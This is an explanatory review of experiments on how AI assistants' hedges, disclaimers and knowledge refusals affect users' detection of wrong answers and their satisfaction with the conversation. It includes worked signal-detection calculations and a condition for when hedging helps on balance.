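# What happens when AI systems say where their knowledge ends: effects on catching errors and on the quality of conversation

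## What does it mean for an AI to state the limits of its knowledge, and how are the effects measured?

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to reply to almost any question. Some of the replies are wrong. A *limit statement* is anything an assistant says about where its knowledge or competence ends, from "I'm not sure" to "I can't answer that". Developers hope these statements will lead people to check the doubtful answers and keep using the sound ones. Researchers test this mostly in experiments with human participants, measuring two outcomes that can conflict: how well people tell wrong answers from right ones, and how good they find the conversation.

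The question matters because chatbots may state wrong answers as confidently as right ones, as Jaidka and Cai (2026) note in *Why we believe chatbots*. Readers then can't tell from the wording which answers are wrong, and people often miss the errors without help.

### Four replies to one question

Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol a healthy adult can take in a day. The usual limit is 4 grams in 24 hours. The assistant might give only that figure. It might write "I'm not sure, but I think it is 4 grams in 24 hours". It might give the figure without hedging, above small print that reads "This assistant can make mistakes". Or it might reply that it cannot answer because it could not find enough relevant information.

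The plain answer contains no limit statement. "I'm not sure, but" is a *hedge*, a phrase attached to one answer to mark it as possibly wrong. The small print is a *standing notice*, a general warning that does not depend on the answer given. The same notice would appear under a reply of "8 grams", a dose that can destroy the liver. The last reply is a *knowledge refusal*, in which the system declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge.

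A hedge can be verbal or numerical. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, contrast "It is possible that Mo will pass the exam" with "There is a 40% chance Mo will pass the exam". They also point out that people hedge for reasons other than doubt. For example, "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" is often a polite way of telling someone that they did. A model that has learned from human writing can produce polite hedges too, and a reader can't be sure whether a given hedge expresses doubt or politeness.

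Many replies contain elements of both a hedge and a refusal, so studies need a rule for classifying them. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, counts any reply that commits to an answer as an attempt, even if it also contains the language of refusal. By that rule, "I can't be certain, but 4 grams" is a hedged answer.

Assistants also refuse for different reasons. An assistant might decline the paracetamol question because the user could be planning an overdose. That would be a safety refusal and would reveal nothing about the assistant's knowledge. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built pairs of requests that differ in little except the reason to refuse. In one template, the user asks how to find a certain person's phone number. The model should refuse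 for lack of knowledge if the person does not exist, and for privacy if the person is real and the number is private.

A refusal because the system lacks knowledge can look identical to one because it is prohibited from answering. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorts refusals by the reason they give (ethics, policy or capacity), with a further category for those that give none. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on knowledge refusals in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. Some participants saw only the sentence "I'm unable to answer that question", while others also saw a reason, either too little relevant information or conflicting information. Without a reason, users can't tell whether the system lacks the knowledge or is prohibited from answering. A user who assumes a prohibition may rephrase the request instead of asking someone who might know, such as a pharmacist.

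### Right or wrong, accepted or rejected

An assistant's answer can be right or wrong, and the user can accept it or not, which gives four cases.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Sound acceptance | Underreliance |
| **Answer is wrong** | Overreliance | Error caught |

*Overreliance* is accepting an AI answer that is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting one that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, uses both terms this way. *Error detection* is the ability to tell the system's wrong answers from its right ones, so measuring it requires data on how people respond to both.

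Rejecting a right answer and acting on a wrong one are not necessarily equally harmful. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) treats overreliance as the more serious failure for ASHAs, India's community health workers. A worker who rejects a right answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, whereas one who acts on a wrong answer may give a patient the wrong dose. This argument depends on the user having other good sources of advice, so someone alone at night with no pharmacist to call loses more by rejecting a right answer than the health worker does.

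The four cases leave out what the user believed before asking, so many experiments have participants commit to an answer, see the AI's advice and then decide again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a narrower definition of overreliance: giving up a correct first answer for wrong advice. Suppose the AI shows 100 people a wrong dose. Forty had already guessed wrong and stay wrong, while 30 of the 60 who had guessed right switch to the AI's figure. The overreliance rate is 70 in 100 under the broad definition and 30 in 60 under the narrow one. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their experiments used the broad approach and ten used measures that depend on the first answer, so two published rates can differ even when people behaved the same way.

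The four cases don't cover knowledge refusals, because a refusal gives no answer to accept or reject. For refusals, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, ask researchers to report the share of all questions that the system answers correctly alongside its accuracy on the questions it attempts. For example, a system might get 70 of 100 questions right if it answered every one. If it declines 40 and gets 54 of the remaining 60 right, its accuracy on attempted questions rises to 90 percent, but the refusals have removed 16 right answers along with 24 wrong ones.

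### Why fewer accepted errors may mean nothing

A warning can reduce overreliance without helping users detect errors. In the invented figures below, users see 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones under each of three arrangements.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Correct decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 90 | 70 | 20 | 120 |
| Warning that lowers all acceptance equally | 70 | 50 | 20 | 120 |
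| Warning mostly on wrong answers | 88 | 40 | 48 | 148 |

In the second row, the warning makes users reject more answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Overreliance falls from 70 to 50, but underreliance rises from 10 to 30. Users catch 20 more errors and reject 20 more right answers, so they make the same number of correct decisions as before. An experimenter who tested only wrong answers would miss the rise in underreliance and call the warning a success. In the third row, users reject mainly the wrong answers.

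Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, puts separate numbers on these two changes, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to the checking of AI-assisted work. Let H be the share of wrong answers that the user rejects, F the share of right answers that she rejects, and z the function that turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

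- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity measures how well users tell wrong answers from right ones. The criterion measures how much evidence they want before they call an answer wrong. With no warning, H is 0.30 and F is 0.10, which gives a sensitivity of 0.76 and a criterion of 0.90. The blanket warning lowers the criterion to 0.26, so users call answers wrong far more readily, and sensitivity falls to 0.52. Sensitivity falls even though the gap between H and F in the table stays at 20 percentage points, because the distance on the bell curve from 10 to 30 percent is longer than from 30 to 50. The warning aimed at wrong answers raises sensitivity to 1.43.

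In a small experiment, a participant might catch all three planted errors, which makes H equal to 1 and z(H) infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the number planted, which turns 3 out of 3 into 3.5 out of 4, or 0.875.

The theory also sets a standard for how suspicious a user should be. She should reject an answer when the cues she sees are at least β times as likely to accompany a wrong answer as a right one. β is the number of right answers per wrong answer, multiplied by how much it matters to keep a right answer and divided by how much it matters to catch a wrong one. If nine answers in ten are right and both matter equally, β is 9, and only strong signs of error justify a rejection. If missing a wrong dose is nine times as bad as discarding a right one, β falls to 1, and slight signs are enough. A user should therefore be more cautious about a dose than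 about a quiz question. On this account, users over-rely on answers when they require too much evidence of error for the stakes, and are reflexively suspicious when they require too little.

### Scoring ratings and warnings

In many experiments, participants rate how likely an answer is to be right instead of accepting or rejecting it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), for example, people judged this from the model's explanation without seeing its internal confidence. For such ratings, the common measure of error detection is the *AUC* ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two right answers are rated 90 and 60, and two wrong ones 70 and 30. The right answer has the higher rating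 in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Subtracting 20 points from every rating leaves the AUC unchanged, so a warning that only lowers all ratings equally does not raise it.

*Calibration* is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated system gives 100 answers, each with 45 percent confidence, about 45 of them should be correct. To measure calibration error, Steyvers and colleagues group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average those gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A system that states 80 percent confidence in every answer and is right 60 percent of the time has a calibration error of 0.20.

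A system can be well calibrated without helping anyone pick out its errors. Yona and colleagues give the example of a system that assigns every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60 percent of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but because every answer has the same score, the scores can't help a user decide which answers to check.

Hedges raise the same problem, because most are either present or absent. *Targeting* is how consistently an assistant hedges its wrong answers and leaves its right ones unhedged. A *false alarm* is a hedge on a right answer, and a *missed error* is a wrong answer without a hedge. Suppose an assistant gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and hedges 6 of the right and 14 of the wrong. There are then 6 false alarms among the 80 right answers and 6 missed errors among the 20 wrong ones. If the assistant hedged all 100 answers, there would be no missed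 errors but 80 false alarms, and the hedges, like the small print, wouldn't help readers tell which answers were wrong.

These scores describe the system's warnings, while sensitivity and AUC, applied to participants' choices and ratings, describe how people respond to them. An experiment needs both. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), participants read recorded exchanges in which a person directs an AI to place puzzle pieces. For each AI reply, they rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that the AI had picked the intended piece and, separately, how confident it sounded. They then chose whether to accept the move, undo it, ask the AI to explain or verify, or give a more specific instruction. Subtracting the percentage of wrong moves accepted from the percentage of right moves accepted gives the "gap" in the invented table. The choices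 did not affect the recorded exchange, so they show what people intend to do, which may differ from what they would do when finishing their own puzzle.

### Measuring the quality of the dialogue

A system can help people catch errors and still be tiresome to talk to. The most direct measure of conversation quality is satisfaction with a single answer. Nahar and colleagues asked "How satisfied are you with the AI's answer?" after each of 18 replies, on a scale from 1 to 5. When the reply was an answer rather than a refusal, they also asked how accurate it seemed. Both questions are useful because a person can like an answer and still doubt its accuracy.

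Participants give an overall rating of the system at the end. In the same experiment, this rating had 13 items, covering warmth, perceived competence, trust, usefulness and the intention to use the system again. Answers to all 13 were correlated, so the researchers averaged them into one score. This is statistically sound, but the score cannot show whether participants found a refusing assistant incompetent or just unfriendly. Intention to use is also only a prediction of behavior, and the participants were reading prepared replies to questions they had not asked. Someone who needs to know the dose tonight may react to a refusal with much less patience or much more gratitude than they did.

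Measures of behaviour capture some of what ratings miss. Time spent is easy to record but hard to interpret, because a person who takes an extra minute after the AI hedges may be checking carefully or may be confused. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, suggest recording whether people open the sources and what they ask next, which helps to distinguish checking from confusion.

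Stating limits can also help repair misunderstandings. Linguists use the word *grounding* for how two speakers make sure they mean the same thing, and Poelitz and colleagues use it to describe what goes wrong in their puzzle. Told to place "the pink spiral piece", an AI that sees two such pieces can pick one silently or say that it is unsure which is meant. Only the second response prompts the human to clarify. A similar misunderstanding can arise with the paracetamol question if the user leaves out that the patient is a child. Researchers can measure repair by counting clarifying questions and corrections, and by checking whether the misunderstanding is gone a turn or two later.

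The four cases are also hard to apply to conversation, because people rarely accept or reject a long reply whole. They keep one paragraph, question another and ask again. Ibrahim and colleagues propose tracking how much of the AI's text ends up in the user's own work and how its influence builds up from turn to turn. For advice with no agreed right answer, they would judge reliance by whether the user reached her goal, perhaps weeks later. Most experiments on limit statements use only factual questions, which are easier to score but less like ordinary use.

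### Why trust and acceptance move apart

Many studies ask participants how much they trust the system, but this does not measure reliance. Jaidka and Cai define trust as an attitude, the willingness to act on an output without checking it, and reliance as the behaviour that may or may not follow. People sometimes rely on systems they claim not to trust, or refuse to rely on systems they rate highly.

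What people do also depends on things other than how they feel about a system. Ibrahim and colleagues mention saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk. The user with the headache may think poorly of chatbots but accept the 4-gram figure because the pharmacy is shut. Another may think highly of them and still read the packet because a mistake would be serious. A third accepts the figure because she already believed it, not because she trusts the chatbot.

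A trust rating also covers the whole system, so it doesn't measure whether people detect errors in individual answers. If a hedge lowers the average rating from 4 to 3, people may have become more wary of the wrong answers or of the right ones, or they may have rated the system lower but still accepted everything it told them.

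## Do users catch more mistakes when the AI says it is unsure?

The most direct test suggests that they do. People who saw "I'm not sure, but" on half of an AI's medical answers rejected 48 percent of its wrong answers, compared with 33 percent for people who saw no hedges. They rejected no more of its right answers than the others did. However, the AI was right only half the time and people could do better by searching for themselves, so almost any reason to distrust it was likely to help.

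### How people do without a hedge

People may hardly notice errors when nothing marks them. In *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024) gave 96 online workers ten questions each, with one prepared reply per question. One question was how to combine hiking with Malbec wine. The right reply recommended Mendoza in Argentina, while the wrong one recommended Penedès in Catalonia and praised its Malbec, which the region does not produce. The researchers inserted the errors by hand and meant them to be easy to spot.

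Workers rated the factual correctness of each reply on a four-point scale, and most ratings were 3 or 4. Łajewska and colleagues report in their text that the errors had no significant effect on any rating. Their results table gives a p-value of 0.014 for rated correctness, so workers may have noticed something, but the table does not mark even a small effect. Some of the wrong replies had a link that failed to support them, and others had no link. Although workers could open the links, they were about as confident in these replies as in correct ones with a proper source.

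In a companion study, 27 workers did notice when a reply covered only one side of a debated subject. Readers can partly detect that flaw from the reply itself, for example when an account of Nixon's legacy mentions only Watergate. But they have to already know that Penedès makes no Malbec or look it up, and a hedge could help them decide when to check. The workers earned a flat $3 and weren't planning a trip, so they may have checked less than a real traveller would.

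A wrong answer can also leave people worse off than no answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants, who were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could also consult an AI model. The researchers chose questions that this model nearly always got wrong.

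In the third experiment, people who had no AI and no money at stake got 28 percent of the questions right, declined to answer 17 percent, and got 55 percent wrong. People with the AI got 10 percent right, declined 1 percent, and got 89 percent wrong. Yet their average confidence was 75.9 out of 100, against 29.6 without the AI. Some of them must have given up answers that would have been correct, because they got fewer questions right than people with no help. Earlier experiments by Shaw and Nave, which Marcoccia and colleagues summarise, also found lower accuracy and higher confidence when the researchers secretly made an AI err.

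Paying participants for accuracy weakened the effect but did not remove it. When participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, those with the AI consulted it a little less often and got 17 percent right instead of 10. In the next experiment, the researchers restated the payment rule at every question, but people with the AI still declined to answer only 8 percent of the questions, compared with 41 percent for people without it. The results were much the same when the AI's answer appeared automatically.

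The researchers picked questions on which the model would fail, so these figures don't estimate how often AI misleads people. Several stronger models they tried often answered all but the hardest question correctly. The experiments do suggest that once people have an answer in front of them, they seem to stop asking whether they know enough to answer. An AI that admitted doubt might bring that caution back, but Marcoccia and colleagues did not test this.

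### Eight medical questions with hedges at random

Kim, Liao and colleagues tested hedges directly in September 2023 (*I'm Not Sure, But…*, 2024). Their 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, such as whether fever is a common symptom of jock itch and whether an adult who has never had chickenpox can get shingles. The researchers chose questions that most people could not answer from memory or settle immediately with a search engine. Participants could use any source.

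One group of 114 participants worked without AI. The rest saw answers that the researchers had adapted from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and attributed to a fictional "AI system A". Four of the eight answers were wrong. For 104 participants, every answer opened with a plain "Yes" or "No". For another 92, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For the remaining 94, half the answers had a general hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

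The researchers randomised which answers carried a hedge so that they could compare the same answer with and without one. A right answer was therefore as likely to carry a hedge as a wrong one.

Everyone who saw the AI had first read a standing notice that its responses might be inaccurate even when they sounded convincing, so the experiment measures the effect of hedges beyond that of the notice.

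| Percent of questions | No hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9 | 74.8 | 77.6 | 58.4 |
| Participant was correct | 63.9 | 72.8 | 67.9 | 74.2 |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5 | 90.2 | 88.7 | 77.9 |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0 | 47.8 | 40.1 | 64.7 |

(The figures are estimates from separate statistical models, so the last two rows do not average exactly to the row above them. People without AI never saw its answers. Their 58.4 percent is how often they reached the same answer on their own.)

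Participants who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often and got more questions right than those who saw no hedges. Both differences were statistically significant. The differences for general hedges were in the same direction but could be due to chance.

There were only two possible answers, so anyone who was correct when the AI was wrong had rejected its answer. The last two rows therefore give overreliance (accepting wrong answers) and underreliance (rejecting right ones). With first-person hedges, overreliance fell from 67.0 to 52.2 percent and underreliance from 11.5 to 9.8 percent. A warning that only made people more suspicious would have raised underreliance. People did get better at telling wrong answers from right ones. Their sensitivity, calculated from these averages, was 0.76 without hedges, 0.96 with general hedges and 1.24 with first-person hedges.

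The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the overall gain in accuracy. Kim and colleagues did not preregister the split between right and wrong answers, and they call it exploratory. The split also compares four questions with four others, so a quirk in one question could noticeably shift the result.

### How random hedges could help

Hedges placed at random helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, which is odd because such hedges don't indicate which answers are wrong. The most likely explanation is that they led some people to search other sources, where they could find the errors.

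Participants' own reports fit this. With first-person wording, they said they had searched the internet themselves for 34.1 percent of hedged answers, compared with 23.0 percent of unhedged ones. They said they had used the AI's answer in 57.4 percent of cases when it was hedged and 73.2 percent when it wasn't. General hedges reduced reported use of the AI's answer by a similar amount, from 79.7 to 62.9 percent, but the rise in searching, from 19.2 to 26.9 percent, was not statistically significant. In written comments, 13 people said the hedges had led them to search, and 11 said the hedges had led them to the linked sources.

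Still, participants who saw the AI searched for only 19.1 percent of the questions when it did not hedge and 27.0 percent when it hedged in the first person, a difference that was not significant. Participants without AI searched for 92.9 percent. Some of the source reading was probably shallow too. Participants who saw the AI said they had drawn on its linked sources for about two-thirds of the questions, but tracking recorded clicks for only about a third. One person said it was enough for a link's title to match the AI's answer.

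Hedges added little time overall, as people in all three groups with AI averaged a little over two minutes per question. With general wording, people spent significantly longer on hedged answers than on the others (2.23 versus 1.84 minutes). With first-person wording, the difference was smaller (2.19 versus 2.00 minutes) and could be chance. People without AI needed only 1.57 minutes and were more accurate than people who saw unhedged answers. First-person hedges closed most of that accuracy gap but did not make people faster.

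### "I'm not sure" against "It's not clear"

Only first-person hedges improved accuracy significantly, but this does not show that developers should prefer them. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in accuracy or agreement, and among the individual answers that carried a hedge, the general wording had the larger effect.

| Percent correct | AI wrong, no hedge on the answer | AI wrong, hedged | AI right, no hedge on the answer | AI right, hedged |
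|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group | 43.6 | 52.0 | 92.9 | 89.2 |
| General group | 32.8 | 48.0 | 94.8 | 83.1 |

(The paper's text gives 92.2 where its chart gives 92.9.)

A general hedge raised the share of people who caught a wrong answer by 15 percentage points, but it also raised the share who rejected a right answer by 12 points. First-person hedges raised these shares by about 8 and 4 points. Neither group was significantly more accurate on hedged answers than on unhedged ones. Accuracy was significantly higher only in the first-person group as a whole, compared with people who never saw a hedge.

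The results for wrong answers without a hedge may explain this. People who never saw a hedge caught 33.0 percent of the AI's errors. Of the errors that had no hedge, the general group caught 32.8 percent and the first-person group caught 43.6 percent. Seeing "I'm not sure" on some answers seems to have made people more careful with all of them, whereas "It's not clear" seems to have affected only the answers it was attached to. Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation and suggest a different one, that first-person messages involve readers more. With about 90 people in each group, the first-person group may also simply have included more careful people.

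Participants' explanations of the hedges give some support to the idea of a wider effect. When asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 20.7 percent of the first-person group mentioned limitations of the AI itself, compared with 7.4 percent of the general group. The general group more often blamed poor or conflicting information or a hard question (51.5 percent, compared with 41.3 percent). Readers who blame the AI rather than the question have a reason to doubt its next answer too.

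Across both groups, 102 of the 186 participants thought the system had been unable to answer the particular question, for example because it had found no sources or conflicting ones. Ten thought the question was inherently difficult, and five took the hedge as encouragement to check. A few more cynically thought the hedge was there to make the AI seem thoughtful, protect its credibility, or avoid liability. Others supposed that the system wasn't allowed to give medical advice without a caveat. The hedges actually had nothing to do with the questions, the sources or the system's abilities, but most of the reasons people gave for them would justify checking.

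First-person hedges also made people less willing to depend on the system. On a five-point scale, with items such as "I can always rely on AI system A to find information", the average was 2.91 with first-person hedges, significantly lower than the 3.25 without hedges and the 3.36 with general ones. One participant complained that the system was "very non-committal". But ratings of the system's competence, honesty and good intentions hardly differed, at 3.90 without hedges, 3.86 with first-person hedges and 4.00 with general ones.

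The lower score would worry a company that wants people to keep using its assistant, but users were right to be less willing to use a system that was wrong half the time. The experiment cannot show whether willingness would fall as much if the system were usually right, or whether people would stop using it.

### A setting that rewards distrust

The AI's low accuracy also affects the main result. Anyone who copied AI system A on all eight questions scored 50 percent, while people working alone averaged 74.2 percent. Anything that got participants to search instead of copying was therefore likely to raise their scores, even if they couldn't tell which answers were wrong. If an assistant got 95 percent of such questions right, people who replaced its answers with their own searches would usually do worse, and whether hedges still helped would depend mainly on how many were attached to right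 answers.

When the researchers added a hedge, they also removed the "Yes" or "No" that opened the answer, so people who saw a hedged answer had to read further to find its conclusion. Some of the extra time and care may have come from this change.

The participants were probably more attentive than ordinary users. Kim and colleagues excluded 252 of the 656 people who completed the study, most often because they failed a check on which questions they had just answered. Of the remaining participants who saw hedges, about 90 percent said they had noticed them, but someone skimming a long reply on a phone might not. The participants were also American crowd workers in 2023 who, on average, used chatbots a few times a month at most, and they answered set questions in a single session. People who see "I'm not sure" every day, or who are asking about their own symptoms, could respond differently.

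### Confident and hedged reasoning

A later experiment, *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), compared hedges with confident language as well as with plain wording. It studied the step-by-step reasoning that many models now write before they give a conclusion. Each of the 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, an AI's reasoning about it, and the AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest contained one planted error: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail.

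The researchers also varied the tone of the reasoning. Hedged reasoning used words such as "might", "possibly" and "seems", confident reasoning used words such as "definitely" and "obvious", and neutral reasoning used milder terms such as "likely". Participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

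| | Hedged | Neutral | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said there was an error (percent) | 50.4 | 47.0 | 40.5 |
| Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | 3.70 | 3.85 | 3.78 |
| Trust (1–7) | 2.56 | 2.70 | 2.70 |

Park and colleagues found a significant effect only for confident wording, which cut the odds that people flagged errors by roughly two-fifths compared with neutral wording. Hedged and neutral reasoning differed by only 3.4 points, and the margins of error overlap almost completely. Tone had no significant effect on agreement or trust.

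Park and colleagues describe the percentages in the first row as averages over the three kinds of error, but the arithmetic suggests otherwise. Participants flagged 39.4 percent of the missing steps, 69.0 percent of the contradictions and 66.3 percent of the invented details, which averages about 58 percent. They also wrongly flagged 15.5 percent of the sound reasoning. The three figures for tone average 46 percent, which is close to the average with sound reasoning included. If so, some of the extra flags under hedged wording may have been mistaken, and we cannot tell from the table whether participants detected errors better or were just readier to say "error". Park and colleagues do report that tone had the strongest effect on missing steps, which suggests that confident wording led participants to miss at least some real errors.

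The same experiment also shows that people can easily become more suspicious without getting much better at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. When the AI's verdict differed from the human annotators' verdict, participants flagged 82 percent of the contradictions in its reasoning, compared with 55 percent when the verdicts matched. But they also flagged 27 percent of the sound reasoning, compared with 4 percent. The gap between the two rates was therefore similar in both cases, at 55 and 51 points. Disliking the conclusion seems to have made participants distrust the reasoning whether or not it was flawed.

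Park's results agree in direction with those of Kim and colleagues, since people objected most often when the wording was least certain. But they support adding hedges less strongly, because the clear difference was between confident and neutral wording. This may be because Kim's unhedged answers, with their flat "Yes" or "No", were closer to Park's confident reasoning than to the neutral version, which already included "likely". If so, much of the benefit comes from removing unjustified certainty, and an assistant that already writes cautiously would gain less from adding "I'm not sure".

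The two experiments also differed in how people could check the answers. Kim's participants could search the internet, while Park's had to find the flaw mainly by comparing the reasoning with the picture and description. Each of Park's participants also saw only one item, so a hedge could not make them warier of later answers, as it may have done in Kim's first-person group.

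## How much depends on warning about the right answers?

An assistant that is usually right gives many more right answers than wrong ones, so it has more chances to hedge a right answer by mistake. If these false alarms lead people to reject right answers, the losses can outweigh the gains from catching more errors. In a puzzle experiment, hedges placed only on errors helped people considerably, but hedges based on the model's own uncertainty brought no clear benefit. Researchers found that five openly available models, without being prompted to hedge, hedged wrong answers only about twice as often as right ones. For an assistant that is right 95 percent of the time, that difference is probably too small for the gains to outweigh the losses.

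### Perfect hedges and realistic ones

Poelitz and colleagues, whose rating scales the first section described, used recordings of a two-player game. A human "Helper" sees a target pattern of four pieces and tells an AI "Worker", GPT-4.1, which ones to place and where. The Worker chooses from 24 pieces, many of which look alike, and the Helper can't see the Worker's board. The Worker often described its choice vaguely or repeated the Helper's own words. For example, "I placed the pink spiral piece" sounds right to the Helper even if the Worker chose the wrong pink spiral.

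The 210 participants, all living in the United Kingdom, judged the Worker's moves from the Helper's point of view. They were in five groups of 41 to 43 people, and each group saw the same moves but had different information.

| What participants saw | Right moves accepted (%) | Wrong moves accepted (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's original message | 79.0 | 78.3 | 0.7 |
| Message plus a precise description of the piece | 78.6 | 57.1 | 21.5 |
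| Description, plus hedges on errors only | 73.7 | 36.4 | 37.3 |
| Description, plus hedges from the model's own uncertainty | 60.1 | 50.2 | 10.0 |
| Original message, with the board visible | 64.8 | 30.1 | 34.8 |

People who saw only the original message could not tell right moves from wrong ones (AUC 0.50). Adding a precise description of the chosen piece cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points, a significant difference, and barely reduced acceptance of right moves. The description gave people something to compare with the Helper's instruction, and it contained no hedge.

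In the third group, the researchers used their knowledge of the right answers to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. These people did about as well as those who could see the board. In the fourth group, the hedges followed a rule that a developer could actually use. The researchers asked the model, in a separate request, how likely each of the 24 pieces was to be the intended one. They then measured how widely the model spread these probabilities, using entropy:

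H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of piece i. Entropy is 0 if the model puts everything on one piece, 0.69 if it is split evenly between two, and 1.39 if it is split evenly among four. The researchers added a hedge whenever entropy exceeded 1.34, a cut-off that made hedges about as common as errors. This rule put hedges on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so 69 percent of the hedges fell on real errors.

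The next table compares each hedged group with the people who saw the same moves and only a description. The figure before each arrow is for the description-only group.

| Percent of moves accepted | Hedges on errors only | Hedges from the model's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, hedged | 59 → 34 | 57 → 41 |
| Right, hedged (false alarm) | no such moves | 87 → 49 |
| Wrong, not hedged (missed error) | 51 → 37 | 56 → 62 |
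| Right, not hedged | 79 → 74 | 69 → 72 |

The paper's abstract says people accepted 36 percent of wrong moves, a figure that combines the 34 percent they accepted with a hedge and the 37 percent they accepted without one. Acceptance of unhedged wrong moves fell from 51 to 37 percent, which suggests that accurate hedges made people warier in general. First-person hedges may have had the same effect in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues.

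With perfect targeting, the drop from 59 to 34 percent was statistically significant, but the drop from 79 to 74 percent on right moves was not. Across all wrong moves, the improvement over the description alone was barely significant (p = 0.049). The gap between right and wrong moves widened by 16 points, but this change was not significant after the researchers' strictest correction for multiple comparisons.

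The evidence on the realistic hedges is weaker than it looks. The drop from 57 to 41 percent on hedged errors could be chance (p = 0.22), and so could the overall 18-point drop on right moves (p = 0.09). The researchers did not separately test the fall from 87 to 49 percent, which is based on 13 moves. They report no significant rise for missed errors either. Realistic hedges clearly worked worse than perfect ones, with a gap 27 points smaller. Compared with no hedges, the gap was 11.5 points smaller, which was not significant (p = 0.14). The abstract's remark that such hedges "can do more harm than good" is plausible but unproven.

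A precision of 69 percent is also only slightly better than chance. The Worker was wrong on about 64 percent of the moves that participants judged, so hedges placed at random would have marked errors almost as often. On these moves, the model's stated probabilities had an AUC of 0.5, meaning they were no better than chance at separating right moves from wrong ones. In effect, the fourth group saw nearly random hedges, much like Kim's participants.

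Yet random hedges seemed to help Kim's participants and did not help the puzzle participants. The most likely reason is that Kim's participants could search for the answer, whereas the puzzle participants could not see the board and had only the messages. A false alarm does less harm when the user can check the answer and then accept it. Some of the lost acceptances in the puzzle may also have done little harm, because asking the Worker to verify its move counted as not accepting it. In a live game, that request might add one message.

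### When hedges help on balance

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 950 right and 50 wrong, and hedges half of each group at random, and that users respond as Kim's participants did to first-person hedges. Users then make about 2 more correct decisions on the 25 hedged wrong answers than they would without hedges, and about 18 fewer on the 475 hedged right answers. The net result is about 16 fewer correct decisions. A hedge helps more on a wrong answer than it hurts on a right one, but far more of the hedged answers are right.

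The general condition needs five quantities:

- p is the share of the assistant's answers that are right.
- h is the share of wrong answers that carry a hedge.
- f is the share of right answers that carry one.
- a is the gain in correct decisions when a wrong answer carries a hedge.
- b is the loss in correct decisions when a right answer carries one.

Wrong answers with a hedge make up (1 − p)h of the total, and right answers with a hedge make up pf. The net change in the share of correct decisions is therefore

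(1 − p)ha − pfb

which is positive only when

h/f > (p / (1 − p)) × (b/a).

The left side is targeting, which is how many times as likely the assistant is to hedge a wrong answer as a right one. On the right side, p/(1 − p) is the number of right answers for each wrong one, and b/a is the harm of a false alarm divided by the benefit of a correct warning.

In Kim's comparison of hedged with unhedged answers, first-person hedges ("I'm not sure") give a = 8.4 and b = 3.7 percentage points, and general hedges ("It's not clear") give a = 15.2 and b = 11.7. The realistic hedges in the puzzle give a = 15.8 and b = 37. The table shows how large h/f must be for each type of hedge.

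| Share of answers that are right | First-person hedges | General hedges | Puzzle hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 1.8 | 3.1 | 9.4 |
| 90% | 4.0 | 6.9 | 21 |
| 95% | 8.4 | 14.6 | 44 |

Hedges placed at random have an h/f of 1. By these figures, they stop helping once the assistant is right more than about 69 percent of the time with first-person wording, 57 percent with general wording, and 30 percent in the puzzle. Kim's system was right half the time, below the limits for both of her wordings, which fits the finding that random hedges did no harm in her study.

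These numbers illustrate the condition but are too uncertain to base a product on. They come from exploratory point estimates with wide margins of error, and Kim's estimates are based on four right and four wrong answers. Using the 92.2 percent from her text instead of the 92.9 percent from her chart lowers b to 3.0, raises the limit for random first-person hedges from 69 to 74 percent, and lowers the ratio needed at 95 percent accuracy from 8.4 to 6.8.

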